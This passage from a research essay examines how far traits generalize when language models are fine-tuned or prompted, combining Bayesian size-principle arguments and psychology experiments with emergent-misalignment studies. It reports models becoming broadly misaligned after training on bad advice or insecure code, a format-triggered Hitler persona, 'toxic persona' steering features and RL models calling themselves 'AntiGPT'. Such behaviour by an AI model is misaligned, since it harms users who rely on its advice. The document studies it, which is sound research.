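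They call this a post hoc explanation rather than a way to predict how a model will generalize from a new dataset, and they suspect a general predictive theory will be hard to find. The complexity penalty is the weak point, because the argument is circular if the only evidence that the birds-only persona is complex is that the model didn't learn it. The argument needs a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on what the model learned.

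### Measuring the complexity penalty

One candidate is description length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a two-part code, in which the learner first spends bits on describing a rule and then on describing the data with the rule's help. The best hypothesis has the shortest total:

$$L(h) + L(D \mid h)$$

A rule that takes $L(h)$ bits to describe has a prior proportional to $2^{-L(h)}$. If the condition "only when the question is about birds" adds three bits, the prior odds are eight to one for the general persona and the forecast breadth is 0.89. If it adds one bit, the odds are two to one and the forecast is 0.67.

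In this framework, the favoured rule depends on the amount of data, because a more complicated rule is favoured only once it saves more bits on the data than the extra bits needed to state it. The birds-only rule saves no bits on a dataset that contains only birds, so adding more birds would never make it the favoured rule.

Neural networks seem to have this kind of preference. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and simple functions correspond to far more settings than complex ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites theory and experiments in which a function's prior probability falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. As with "grue", though, what counts as simple depends on the starting vocabulary, which for a fine-tuned model is whatever its weights already encode.

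Weight changes can be measured directly. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on ordinary questions paired with subtly wrong answers, for example about medicine. Every model became broadly misaligned. They then tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine.

Mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad advice to medicine, but penalizing changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere did. The penalty, which was added to the training loss, was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on questions from other domains. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. The models could therefore represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training did not lead to it.

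With both solutions in hand, Soligo and colleagues compared them in three ways:

- **Efficiency:** the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data for a given parameter norm, which is the overall size of the weight change.
- **Stability:** when they disturbed the learned change slightly, the loss rose less for the general solution.
- **Significance:** for a given norm, the general solution had a larger effect on the model's predictions of ordinary pre-training text.

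Part of the efficiency result is unsurprising. Training without the extra penalty can find the most efficient solution available, so its solution should rarely be less efficient than one found with the penalty. The stability result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it.

To get from parameter norm to a prior, a forecaster could assume that weight changes follow a bell curve centred on no change, with spread $\sigma$. If $w_n$ and $w_b$ are the narrow and broad weight changes, the prior odds in favour of the broad solution are then roughly

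$$\exp\left(\frac{\lVert w_n\rVert^2 - \lVert w_b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sign of the difference shows which solution the prior favours, but the size of the odds depends on $\sigma$, which nobody has measured. The norms could therefore support a forecast of "broad" but not a numerical forecast such as 0.7. Getting them also requires training both solutions, and in that time the forecaster could fine-tune the model once and measure its breadth. The norms would save work only if a gap measured on one dataset carried over to others. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they did not test them as predictors.

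Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several schedules, some of which repeatedly raise the rate to move the model out of a poor solution. No run stayed clearly better aligned than the others while learning the financial data equally well. The apparent differences between runs shrank with more test answers.

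The penalty does not always prevent a model from learning a conditional persona. Betley and colleagues wrote 90 harmless answers that together match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and gave them a distinctive format. They mixed these with ordinary examples, which made up 97% of the dataset. The resulting model behaved like Hitler when the format was present and normally when it was not. The general persona no longer fitted the data, so the model learned the conditional one. It is unclear why mixing worked here but failed for medical advice. A distinctive format may be an easier cue to learn than the boundary of a topic.

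### Personas that exist before fine-tuning

If pre-training sets the prior, researchers should be able to find traces of the broad dispositions in a model before fine-tuning it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data because they expected the important features to form during pre-training.

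They then compared each feature's activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 whose activity had grown most. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model, adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its internal activity while it wrote an answer. For ten features, adding the direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

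The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including one that responds to long passages of satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens such personas because they make those answers more probable, and that this also brings out the personas' other behaviour.

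Their reinforcement-learning experiments support this reading. They rewarded reasoning models for giving bad advice instead of showing them written examples of it. A reward is a single number and holds far less information than thousands of written answers, yet the models became broadly misaligned. In their written reasoning, some referred to themselves as "AntiGPT" or as having a "bad boy persona". If so little information is enough to produce a broad disposition, the models probably had most of that disposition already.

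In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turn this idea into a general method of prediction. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that question. The prior is then the set of characters the model can simulate, weighted by how likely it is to adopt each one as the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is.

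Persona features show that a disposition is available to a model, but not how strongly the model favours it. Wang and colleagues also found their ten features by working backwards from misaligned models, whereas Nadaf extracted a similar set of persona directions before any misaligned model existed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* extends the steering result to four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering a single feature produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features in three of the models averaged 0.2% or less. But the features whose activity grew most during fine-tuning were not the ones with the largest effect when steered, so neither the growth in activity nor the steering effect can simply be taken as a measure of the prior.

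Li and colleagues doubt that a general evil persona explains much. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models under a system prompt that told them to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, misbehaviour again fell with distance from the training data (average rank correlation −0.75). In the prompted models, the correlation averaged −0.08 and varied widely between models.

Li and colleagues also question Soligo and colleagues' finding that models trained on different bad datasets learn nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. In the Olmo model, they found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. There may therefore be several broad dispositions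 with different priors, and the wording and format of the examples could affect which one the model learns. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

### Ways to estimate the prior beforehand

The estimate that takes the least compute is how often the trait appears when the model answers the test questions without any demonstrations. But the most interesting traits are rare, so a few hundred answers may not reveal them. The empty-context baseline of Liu and colleagues was 0 out of 256, which is compatible with any true rate up to about 1.2%. That result can't distinguish a prior of one in a hundred from a prior of one in a million. The count also doesn't show whether the rare reckless answers come from a narrow rule or a broad disposition.

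Safety training may also hide dispositions, so some researchers test models without it, though the scores Zhang and colleagues collected from raw pre-trained models were only a weak guide. Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% on misalignment before any bad advice, yet fine-tuning on written examples left it about as misaligned as the normal version. When they used reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the normal one. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already gives, so its initial behaviour matters more. Zero-example behaviour might therefore predict the effects of reinforcement learning better than those of fine-tuning on written answers.

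A second approach, iterated elicitation, comes from psychology. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. To find the model's prior for how long men live, they told it a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, put that age in a fresh prompt, and repeated. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each.

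The method works because the prior is a resting point of the chain. Suppose a hypothesis $h$ comes from the prior, the data $d$ come from $h$, and the model then samples a new hypothesis $h'$ from its posterior. The new hypothesis also follows the prior:

$$\sum_{d} P(h' \mid d) \sum_{h} P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = \sum_{d} P(h' \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h')$$

After enough rounds, the starting value no longer matters and the answers are samples from the prior.

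GPT-4's most common answers about everyday quantities, such as film running times and cake baking times, matched those from earlier experiments with people. When Zhu and Griffiths asked about coins, the chains drifted towards coins that almost always land on the same side, as they do with people. The elicited priors also helped slightly in predicting other answers. For judgments about whether a protein switches a gene on, a Bayesian model with the elicited prior correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a model that treated all causal strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the elicited prior gave a higher correlation (0.79 compared with 0.72) but a slightly larger typical error.

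The proof assumes that the model samples its answers from a posterior. If the model always gives its best guess, the chain may not converge to the prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) therefore returns to the coin task to distinguish random from deterministic answering.

Zhu and Griffiths's hypotheses were all numbers. To adapt their method to a trait, the experimenter could show the model a few answers, ask it to describe the person who wrote them, generate new answers from the description, and repeat. With the invented priors from the finance example, about 98 of 100 chains would end with a description of a careful adviser, leaving only about two for comparing the narrow rule with the broad disposition. A usable estimate would therefore need thousands of chains. Refusals would also be an obstacle, since GPT-4 usually declined to speculate about sensitive subjects such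 as elections and market prices.

Underspecified demonstrations avoid the problem of rare traits because they rule out the careful adviser from the start. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used them to test two versions of GPT-3, now several generations old. In one test, the model was given 16 labelled reviews. All the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones were about restaurants, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. The paper then measured how often the model's labels matched each reading on 1,200 test reviews where the two readings disagreed, such as praise for a restaurant.

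Both the raw model and the version trained to follow instructions strongly preferred a review's sentiment to its subject, length or punctuation. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the raw model tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version used the meaning. A prior measured on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for another. Strong preferences were also hard to override. The instruction-trained version kept using sentiment even when Si and colleagues added an instruction to use punctuation, or demonstrations that only punctuation could explain.

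This design comes closest to what a forecast of breadth needs, since eight reckless answers about money are also underspecified demonstrations. But testing the finance demonstrations on other topics would measure the result rather than predict it, so a forecaster would have to estimate the odds from one topic and apply them to another. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the misalignment rates for extreme-sports and financial advice were less than two points apart, so a forecast carried over from one to the other would have been very close. Two similar datasets are too little evidence to establish a method, though. Si and colleagues took only the most probable label, so a 55% preference and a 95% preference could have produced the same score. A forecaster should record the probability of each answer or sample many answers.

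Both methods work through prompts, so the prior they measure might not apply to fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues put eight demonstrations of evil answers in the prompt, the model's misbehaviour tended to rise with distance from the insecure-code data (an average correlation of 0.43), whereas misbehaviour fell with distance in the models fine-tuned on that data.

The remaining approach is to count how often a disposition appears in the training text, as Betley and colleagues do informally when they contrast nineteenth-century speakers with birds-only ones. Most models' training text is secret, so *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* used a million web documents from an open collection as a substitute. The documents that most activated the harmful features were largely about villains, domination and abuse, or shared a mocking tone. But how often a feature was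 active barely correlated with how much misalignment it caused (0.17 over 23 features, which could easily be chance).

The documents themselves also did not reliably make models misaligned. After fine-tuning on human-written documents, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent in 32% of its answers. When the same team had a language model write new questions and answers based on those documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with under 10% incoherent. Random documents treated the same way gave 4.0% in the same model. One of the team's interpretations is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that answers in an assistant's style do this more efficiently than web pages. Zhang and colleagues did get broad misalignment from human-written answers to chemistry questions, and more of it from heavily down-voted answers than from popular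 ones, so human authorship does not prevent it. Counting the villains in the training text would not measure how easily the model can adopt one of them as the assistant's persona.

### What people infer from a single act

Psychologists have studied a similar inference in people, who routinely judge someone's character from one action. In 1979, Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people expect good character to show more consistently than bad character. They expect an honest person to act honestly nearly all the time, but a dishonest person to act honestly whenever it suits them. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston later used this to explain why bad acts weigh more than good ones in judgments of morality. A bad act is more diagnostic, meaning that it better distinguishes bad people from good ones.

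In Bayesian terms, the asymmetry comes from the likelihoods. Suppose people think that a dishonest person lies 30% of the time and an honest person 1% of the time. One lie then multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 30, while one truthful statement multiplies the odds of honesty by only 99/70, or about 1.4. An observer who starts out 90% sure that a stranger is honest would be 77% sure that the stranger is dishonest after a single lie.

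People do seem to infer dishonesty from a single act. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* cites an experiment by Trafimow and Schneider in which one dishonest act led most people to describe the actor as dishonest. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* treats cheating on an exam as good evidence of dishonesty, but refraining from plagiarism in schoolwork as weak evidence of honesty. Its examples for ability follow the opposite pattern. Designing a new style of clothing is good evidence of creativity, but buying an outfit seen on television is poor evidence of a lack of creativity, because creative people do that too.

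The pattern may not hold for milder behaviour. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* argues that, for moderate traits, people find it easier to imagine a moral person acting immorally than an immoral person acting morally. If so, one slightly unfair act should be weaker evidence of bad character than a serious one.

If language models generalized in the same way, they should generalize more broadly from a few immoral demonstrations than from the same number of moral ones, from serious wrongdoing than from minor unfairness, and from brilliant answers than from foolish ones. Testing the first prediction would require matched good and bad demonstrations on one topic and a model that starts out between good and bad. An ordinary assistant already behaves well, so good examples have little room to improve it. No one seems to have published this comparison.

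The existing evidence is indirect and mixed. Del Pinal and colleagues showed that narrow ethical training can make a model safer in every area they tested, so good behaviour spreads too, but they had no matched set of bad examples. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then removed almost all of the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. This may look like the reverse of the human pattern only because the model had the good persona before, so that persona's prior was presumably high. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also describes a nearly instant recovery, but it depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. After matching the lengths, the experimenters could still move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

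Other work tests how models judge other people's bad acts. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) gave models a scenario in which a doctor bills an insurer for more services than patients received, and had them rate possible motives from 1 to 6. The result in the title suggests that models tend not to infer bad character from a bad act. That would be another departure from the human pattern if it carried over to the models' own behaviour. It might not, since a model could rate the doctor charitably and still become broadly dishonest after fine-tuning on fraudulent bills.

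## Weighing the demonstrations: the size principle and how examples are chosen

The finance calculation gave eight reckless answers about money the same probability under the narrow rule and the broad disposition, although a generally reckless assistant would be unlikely to keep to one topic. Whether the shared topic is evidence for the narrow rule depends on how the examples were chosen.

### Strong and weak sampling

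In the number game, suppose the person presenting the examples draws them at random from the numbers that the program accepts. This is strong sampling, which Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, built into a general model of how people extend a concept to new cases. If a hypothesis $h$ contains $|h|$ numbers, each has a $1/|h|$ chance of coming up, so $n$ independent draws have the probability

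$$P(D \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

as long as $h$ contains all the examples. If it lacks even one, the probability is zero. A smaller hypothesis therefore makes the same examples more probable, and its advantage multiplies with every further example. That is the size principle.

Now suppose the presenter picks numbers between 1 and 100 without regard to the program, then checks whether the program accepts them. This is weak sampling. The chance of picking any particular number is 1/100 whether the program accepts seven numbers or fifty, so n examples have the same probability, $(1/100)^n$, under every hypothesis that fits them. The examples can only eliminate hypotheses that don't fit.

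There are 7 powers of two up to 100 (counting 1) and 50 even numbers. Under strong sampling, the single example 16 has a probability of 1/7 if the rule is "powers of two" and 1/50 if it is "even numbers", a ratio of about 7 to 1. For the three examples 16, 8 and 2, the probabilities are 1/343 and 1/125,000, a ratio of about 364 to 1. With equal priors and no other candidates, the posterior for "powers of two" is 0.88 after one example and 0.997 after three. Under weak sampling, it is 0.5 after either one or three examples.

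The same reasoning works for things other than numbers. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of Austin, Dallas and Houston, which fit both "US cities" and "Texas cities" but would be an unlikely sample from the whole country.

The size principle only works with a restricted list of hypotheses. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, point out that a learner who gave every possible set of objects the same prior would always prefer the set containing only the examples, and so would never generalize. For the finance demonstrations, the equivalent hypothesis is "be reckless in answer to exactly these eight questions". It is the smallest hypothesis that fits all eight demonstrations, so the learner will prefer it unless its prior is very low.

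### Suspicious coincidences in word learning

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the principle with invented words. On some trials, participants saw one picture, such as a Dalmatian, and learned that it was a "fep". On others they saw three feps, which could be three Dalmatians, three dogs of different breeds or three different animals. They then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures that included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals. Similar trials used vegetables and vehicles, and the percentages below are averages over all three kinds of object.

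After one Dalmatian, the 22 adults chose the other dogs 76% of the time. After three Dalmatians, they chose them only 16% of the time, although the two extra Dalmatians had not ruled out any meaning that the first one allowed. If "fep" meant any dog, three Dalmatians in a row would be what Xu and Tenenbaum call a suspicious coincidence. Varied examples had the opposite effect. Three dogs of different breeds raised the figure from 76% to 91%. After a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, people chose the other animals 87% of the time, compared with 9% after a single Dalmatian.

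Thirty-six children aged three and four showed a similar pattern with toys. They chose the other dogs 31% of the time after one example and 13% after three of the same breed. But the children who saw three examples also heard the word three times, and the repetition alone might have changed their choices. In a further experiment with 36 children, the experimenter therefore picked up the single object three times and named it each time. Children still chose the other dogs more often after one example (40%) than after three (6%). They seemed to respond to the number of separate examples rather than how often they heard the word.

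Spencer, Perone and colleagues, in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, challenged this account. They got the usual result when people saw the three examples side by side. But when the pictures appeared one at a time, for a second each, people extended the word to other dogs more often after three Dalmatians than after one. They suggest that people who see three Dalmatians together notice the details the dogs share, while people who see them in sequence mainly remember that they were all dogs. Grant, Nematzadeh and Stevenson (2016), in *The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization*, reproduced both the original effect and its reversal with a model in which specific features fade from memory faster than general ones and repeated features attract less attention.

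A Bayesian learner might do the same by changing its sampling assumption, since someone who took the three pictures for repeated views of one dog should not treat them as three independent draws. In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues let a Bayesian model use whichever assumption fitted each experiment better. A rival model, which simulates interacting populations of neurons, still fitted the data better. This is unsurprising, because the number of examples has no effect in their version of weak sampling, so assuming it could remove the narrowing but not reverse it.

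Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, found a simpler cause for most of the disagreement, which was the order of the trials. In the experiments that showed one picture at a time, the trials with three examples had also come before the trials with one. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 adults each, varying the timing, the order of the trials and two other details of the procedure. The table gives the range of effect sizes in standard deviations. A positive number means people generalized more narrowly after three examples than after one.

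| | One-example trials first | Three-example trials first |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures shown together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Pictures shown one at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

Order made a very large difference, while timing made little. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have already seen three Dalmatians treat the next one as a fourth, so they generalize narrowly even on what the experimenter regards as a one-example trial. This explanation doesn't fit well with the finding that using a new word for the single Dalmatian made no difference, since a new word should have signalled a new category. Lewis and Frank suspect that people paid little attention to the words. They have only a speculative explanation for the small reversal in the bottom right of the table, but the main effect looks solid. The model comparison by Jenkins and colleagues is less informative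 than it seems, because the data they fitted came from the experiments in which order and timing had changed together.

The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. An experimenter comparing one demonstration with three should start a new conversation for each condition, because anything earlier in the prompt is also an example.

### Most people are somewhere in between

Strong sampling is a natural assumption in word learning, since a speaker who teaches a word normally picks things that the word describes. Lewis and Frank cite other experiments in which people narrowed their generalizations only when an informative teacher had chosen the examples. In the number game, Tenenbaum told participants that the examples were random picks from the numbers the program accepted. People may not assume this when nobody tells them where the examples came from.

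Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, allow for assumptions between the two extremes. In their model, the learner thinks that each example has a probability $\theta$ of being a strong sample and otherwise treats it as a weak one. If there are $|X|$ possible items in total, an example that fits $h$ has the probability

$$P(x \mid h, \theta) = (1-\theta)\frac{1}{|X|} + \theta\frac{1}{|h|}$$

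Setting $\theta$ to 0 gives weak sampling, and 1 gives strong sampling. At 0.2, each example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 3 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 under strong sampling. Three examples favour it by 28 to 1, compared with 364 to 1.

They justify the compromise with an example. Someone learning how strong beer is might try two bottles of the same Australian lager, then a similar lager, then a pale ale, and find that all four are between 4% and 5% alcohol. These four bottles are weaker evidence about beer in general than four independent draws would be, because the second bottle gives no information beyond the first and all the brands come from one country.

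In the first experiment, 22 students saw a few temperatures at which a bacterium can survive, then judged how likely it was to survive at 24 others. The experimenters then added more examples and asked again. Two similar problems concerned soil acidity and the hours when an animal forages. Strong sampling predicts that as more examples fall within the range already seen, people should become more doubtful about values outside it. They did, but their estimates fell by an average of only 2.3 percentage points each time the experimenters added examples. In a second experiment with 20 people, the drop was 3.0 points.

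People varied widely around these averages. When Navarro and colleagues fitted $\theta$ separately for each person and problem, the best values ranged from near 0 to 1. In the second experiment, some participants read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit, which implies strong sampling, while others read that they had gathered the fruit more or less at random. The story had no detectable effect on $\theta$. However, Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the instructions made strong sampling explicit, though not consistently. A hint about where the examples came from may be too weak to change what people assume.

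More examples can also make people generalize more broadly. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, compared people who saw examples of one category with people who saw examples of two contrasting categories. With one category, additional examples made people generalize more narrowly. With two, additional examples of one category made people extend it further towards the other. Neither of the standard models they examined predicts both effects, because a model based on the size principle always narrows with more examples, while a model that adds up a new item's similarity to every stored example always widens. Most sets of demonstrations of a trait resemble the one-category case, but a set that mixes reckless and careful answers contains two categories.

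Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested for the principle in judgments of similarity. The principle implies that a shared feature should make two animals seem more alike when few other animals have it. They estimated how much each feature contributed to people's similarity ratings, then correlated the logarithm of that contribution with the logarithm of the number of objects that had the feature. The correlation averaged −0.43 over 15 categories of words, such as birds and tools, −0.63 over 17 older datasets, and about −0.42 over five sets of photographs, for which a neural network supplied the features.

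The direction is consistent, but the −0.63 deserves little weight. Many of the older datasets left only a handful of usable features, and the −1.00 for fish comes from just two, when two points always give a perfect correlation. The slopes also varied widely, and Peterson and Griffiths could not explain why. They describe an earlier derivation that reaches the same relationship without assuming random sampling. It assumes instead that people prefer features found only in very similar things. So these results suggest that people favour small categories, but not that each new example strengthens the preference, which we would need to know to forecast breadth.

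### Three hypotheses about a trait

To apply the principle to a trait, suppose that conversations cover 20 equally common topics, one of which is money. The three hypotheses, with invented priors, are an ordinary assistant (0.95), a broad trait such as recklessness (0.045), and a rule that confines the trait to money (0.005). An answer shows the trait with probability 0.9 where the trait applies and 0.05 elsewhere. These priors favour the broad trait over the rule by nine to one, whereas the earlier finance example favoured the narrow rule by three to one.

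Under weak sampling, the topic of a demonstration says nothing about the assistant, so only the answer counts. After one reckless answer about money, the posterior for the broad trait is

$$\frac{0.045 \times 0.9}{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.045 \times 0.9 + 0.005 \times 0.9} = 0.44$$

Under strong sampling, the topic counts too. The ordinary assistant and the broad trait both give money a probability of 1/20, while the one-topic rule gives it a probability of 1. The posterior becomes

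$$\frac{0.045 \times 0.9 \times \frac{1}{20}}{0.95 \times 0.05 \times \frac{1}{20} + 0.045 \times 0.9 \times \frac{1}{20} + 0.005 \times 0.9} = 0.23$$

The same steps give the posterior of the broad trait after other sets of demonstrations:

| Reckless demonstrations | Weak sampling | Strong sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| One about money | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Two about money | 0.85 | 0.02 |
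| Three about money | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| One about money, one about travel | 0.93 | 0.94 |

With weak sampling, further demonstrations about money eliminate the ordinary assistant but leave the odds of the broad trait over the rule at nine to one, so the probability of the broad trait levels off at 0.90. With strong sampling, each demonstration about money also multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 20. The first demonstration still raises the probability of the broad trait, because it is strong evidence against an ordinary assistant, but the second lowers it below its starting value.

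The out-of-domain rate follows the same pattern. Under strong sampling, it goes from 9% with no demonstrations to 24% after one and 7% after two. Breadth, the out-of-domain rise divided by the in-domain rise, falls from 0.27 after one demonstration to slightly below zero after two. Under weak sampling, the out-of-domain rate climbs from 9% to 42% and then 77%, while breadth stays at 0.90. Here the trait is getting stronger at nearly the same pace in and out of domain, but a forecaster who watched only the out-of-domain rate would think it was getting broader.

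With the second topic included, the sampling assumption barely affects the result. If the rule is true, a reckless answer about travel is improbable under weak sampling and impossible under strong sampling, so both calculations give about 0.93.

The forecast depends heavily on the figure of 20 topics, and nobody knows the right figure. It sets the share of conversations that the learner expects to be about money. If that share were one half, each demonstration about money would favour the narrow rule by a factor of only 2, and it would take four of them to overturn the nine-to-one prior. Topics, unlike the numbers in the number game, have no natural units to count, and dividing them more finely makes the narrow rule smaller and the forecast narrower.

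The assumption that the demonstrations are independent is also doubtful. A researcher who writes eight questions about money has probably chosen the topic only once. The coincidence then counts once, as with the later bottles of beer, and favours the rule by a factor of 20 however many demonstrations follow. With more demonstrations, the probability of the broad trait settles at 9/29, or 0.31. Full strong sampling puts it near zero, but treating the topic as a single choice seems a more sensible reading of how people assemble such sets.

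Under mixed sampling with 20 topics, each demonstration about money favours the rule by a factor of $1 + 19\theta$. At $\theta = 0.2$ this factor is 4.8, so two demonstrations overturn the prior, while at $\theta = 0.01$ it takes 13 demonstrations. Navarro and colleagues note that with enough examples, any $\theta$ above zero leads to the same conclusion as strong sampling. A small $\theta$ might therefore have no visible effect in a prompt with eight demonstrations but decide the result in a dataset with thousands.

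### Scoring the answers and reading the questions

This part derives which assumption should describe a language model from the size principle, not from experiments. The answer differs for fine-tuning and prompting.

A demonstration consists of a question $q$ and an answer $a$, so its log-probability under a hypothesis has two parts:

$$\log P(q, a \mid h) = \log P(q \mid h) + \log P(a \mid q, h)$$

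The size principle affects only the first part, where the one-topic rule gains its factor of 20 by predicting that the question will be about money. The rule and the broad trait do equally well on the second part because both predict a reckless answer to a question about money.

Developers commonly fine-tune chat models with a loss that scores only the answers. This drops the first part, so training doesn't reward the model for predicting topics. Only the weak-sampling likelihood remains, so the choice between the rule and the broad trait should depend only on the prior. In psychology, Navarro and colleagues regard weak sampling as the correct model when people learn to label items that someone else has picked, and strong sampling as correct when people see only positive examples of a concept. Answer-only training resembles the first case, with the question as the item and the answer as its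 label.

The description-length argument about birds assumed that only the answers had to be encoded, so the birds-only rule saved no bits on a dataset of birds. If the learner also had to encode the questions, and birds were one of 20 equally common topics, the rule would save about 4.3 bits per example. The first example alone would then save more than the three bits needed to encode the birds-only condition.

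The bird-name and insecure-code results fit the derivation, because each dataset covered one subject and still had broad effects. With 20 topics and a $\theta$ of only 0.0001, the 6,000 insecure-code examples would still favour the narrow rule by about 88,000 to 1. So either this kind of training is almost exactly weak sampling, or counting examples in Bayes' rule is the wrong way to describe it. The second possibility would be more likely if the broad effects are a by-product of optimization, as in the accumulation account.

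A prompt is different because the model reads every token in it, including the questions. Pre-training also required the model to predict all the text in a document, which rewards learning that a page with eight questions about money will probably continue with a ninth. The model therefore has the information that strong sampling needs, but it may not use it to judge how far a trait extends. It could expect more questions about money and still give a reckless answer to one about loneliness.

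The format of the prompt should matter too. In a chat, the user chooses the questions and the assistant only answers them. If all eight questions are about money, that reflects the user's interests and isn't evidence about the limits of the assistant's character, so weak sampling is the reasonable assumption. If the same demonstrations appear as a list of worked examples by a single author, that author chose both the questions and the answers, so the lack of variety is stronger evidence that the trait is limited to money.

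### Predictions for number and variety

The derivation leads to several testable predictions. "Fine-tuning" here means training scored only on the answers. The predictions for prompts apply if the model treats the demonstrations as strong samples.

- More demonstrations on one topic should leave breadth unchanged in fine-tuning, once the in-domain rate has risen enough to measure it. In a prompt they should reduce breadth, and the out-of-domain rate may rise before it falls.
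- With the number of demonstrations fixed, adding a second topic should matter far more in a prompt. In the illustration, replacing the second money question with one about travel raises the broad trait from 0.02 to 0.94 under strong sampling, but only from 0.85 to 0.93 under weak sampling.
- A middling amount of variety should produce a middling breadth. Just as three breeds of dog suggest "dog" and not "animal", reckless answers about savings, mortgages and insurance should suggest recklessness about personal finance, at least in a prompt.
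- Copies and close paraphrases of a demonstration should narrow generalization less than new questions on the same topic, if models resemble the children who heard one object named three times.
- An innocent reason for the topic, such as a note that all the questions come from a bank's website, should make a prompted model generalize more broadly, because it explains the coincidence away. The same note should do little in fine-tuning, where there was no coincidence to explain.
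- Fine-tuning on the questions as well as the answers should reduce breadth. This is the most direct test, since the data stay the same and only the scoring changes. A null result would be hard to interpret, though, because the network might learn to predict questions about money without connecting them to recklessness.

Careful answers on other topics should reduce breadth under either assumption, because they are direct evidence against the broad trait. After two reckless answers about money, the broad trait has probability 0.85 under weak sampling. One careful answer about travel lowers this to 0.37, and a second lowers it to 0.06. But in experiments by Soligo and colleagues, good advice on other subjects did not confine the effect of the bad medical advice to medicine. The weak-sampling calculation fails on this case, one of the few that have been tested, unless the prior against a medicine-only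 rule is strong enough to outweigh the good advice.

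## Whether language models follow the size principle

The predictions for prompted models assume that they treat demonstrations as sampled from the concept. Two teams tested this assumption in the number game, where a model's yes-or-no answers about new numbers give some indication of which rule it has inferred.

### The number game and a city game

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, all since surpassed by newer ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked each model about every number up to 100, as Bigelow and Piantadosi had asked people. They used 146 of the same example sets, leaving out any set that fit only one of the 33 mathematical rules, because a preference for smaller rules can appear only when at least two rules fit the set.

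The city game worked the same way, except that no people played it. The team wrote 50 sets of four cities and also tested the first one, two and three cities of each, which left 181 usable sets. The 18 hypotheses ranged in size from 12 cities in Oceania to 449 in the Northern Hemisphere.

To score a model, the team compared the set of items it accepted, $A$, with each hypothesis $h$ that fit the examples, using the F1 score:

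$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap h|}{|A| + |h|}$$

The score is 1 if the model accepts exactly the members of $h$ and 0 if it accepts none of them. A learner that follows the size principle should agree best with the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples, and this agreement should increase as examples accumulate. People's answers in the number game showed both patterns.

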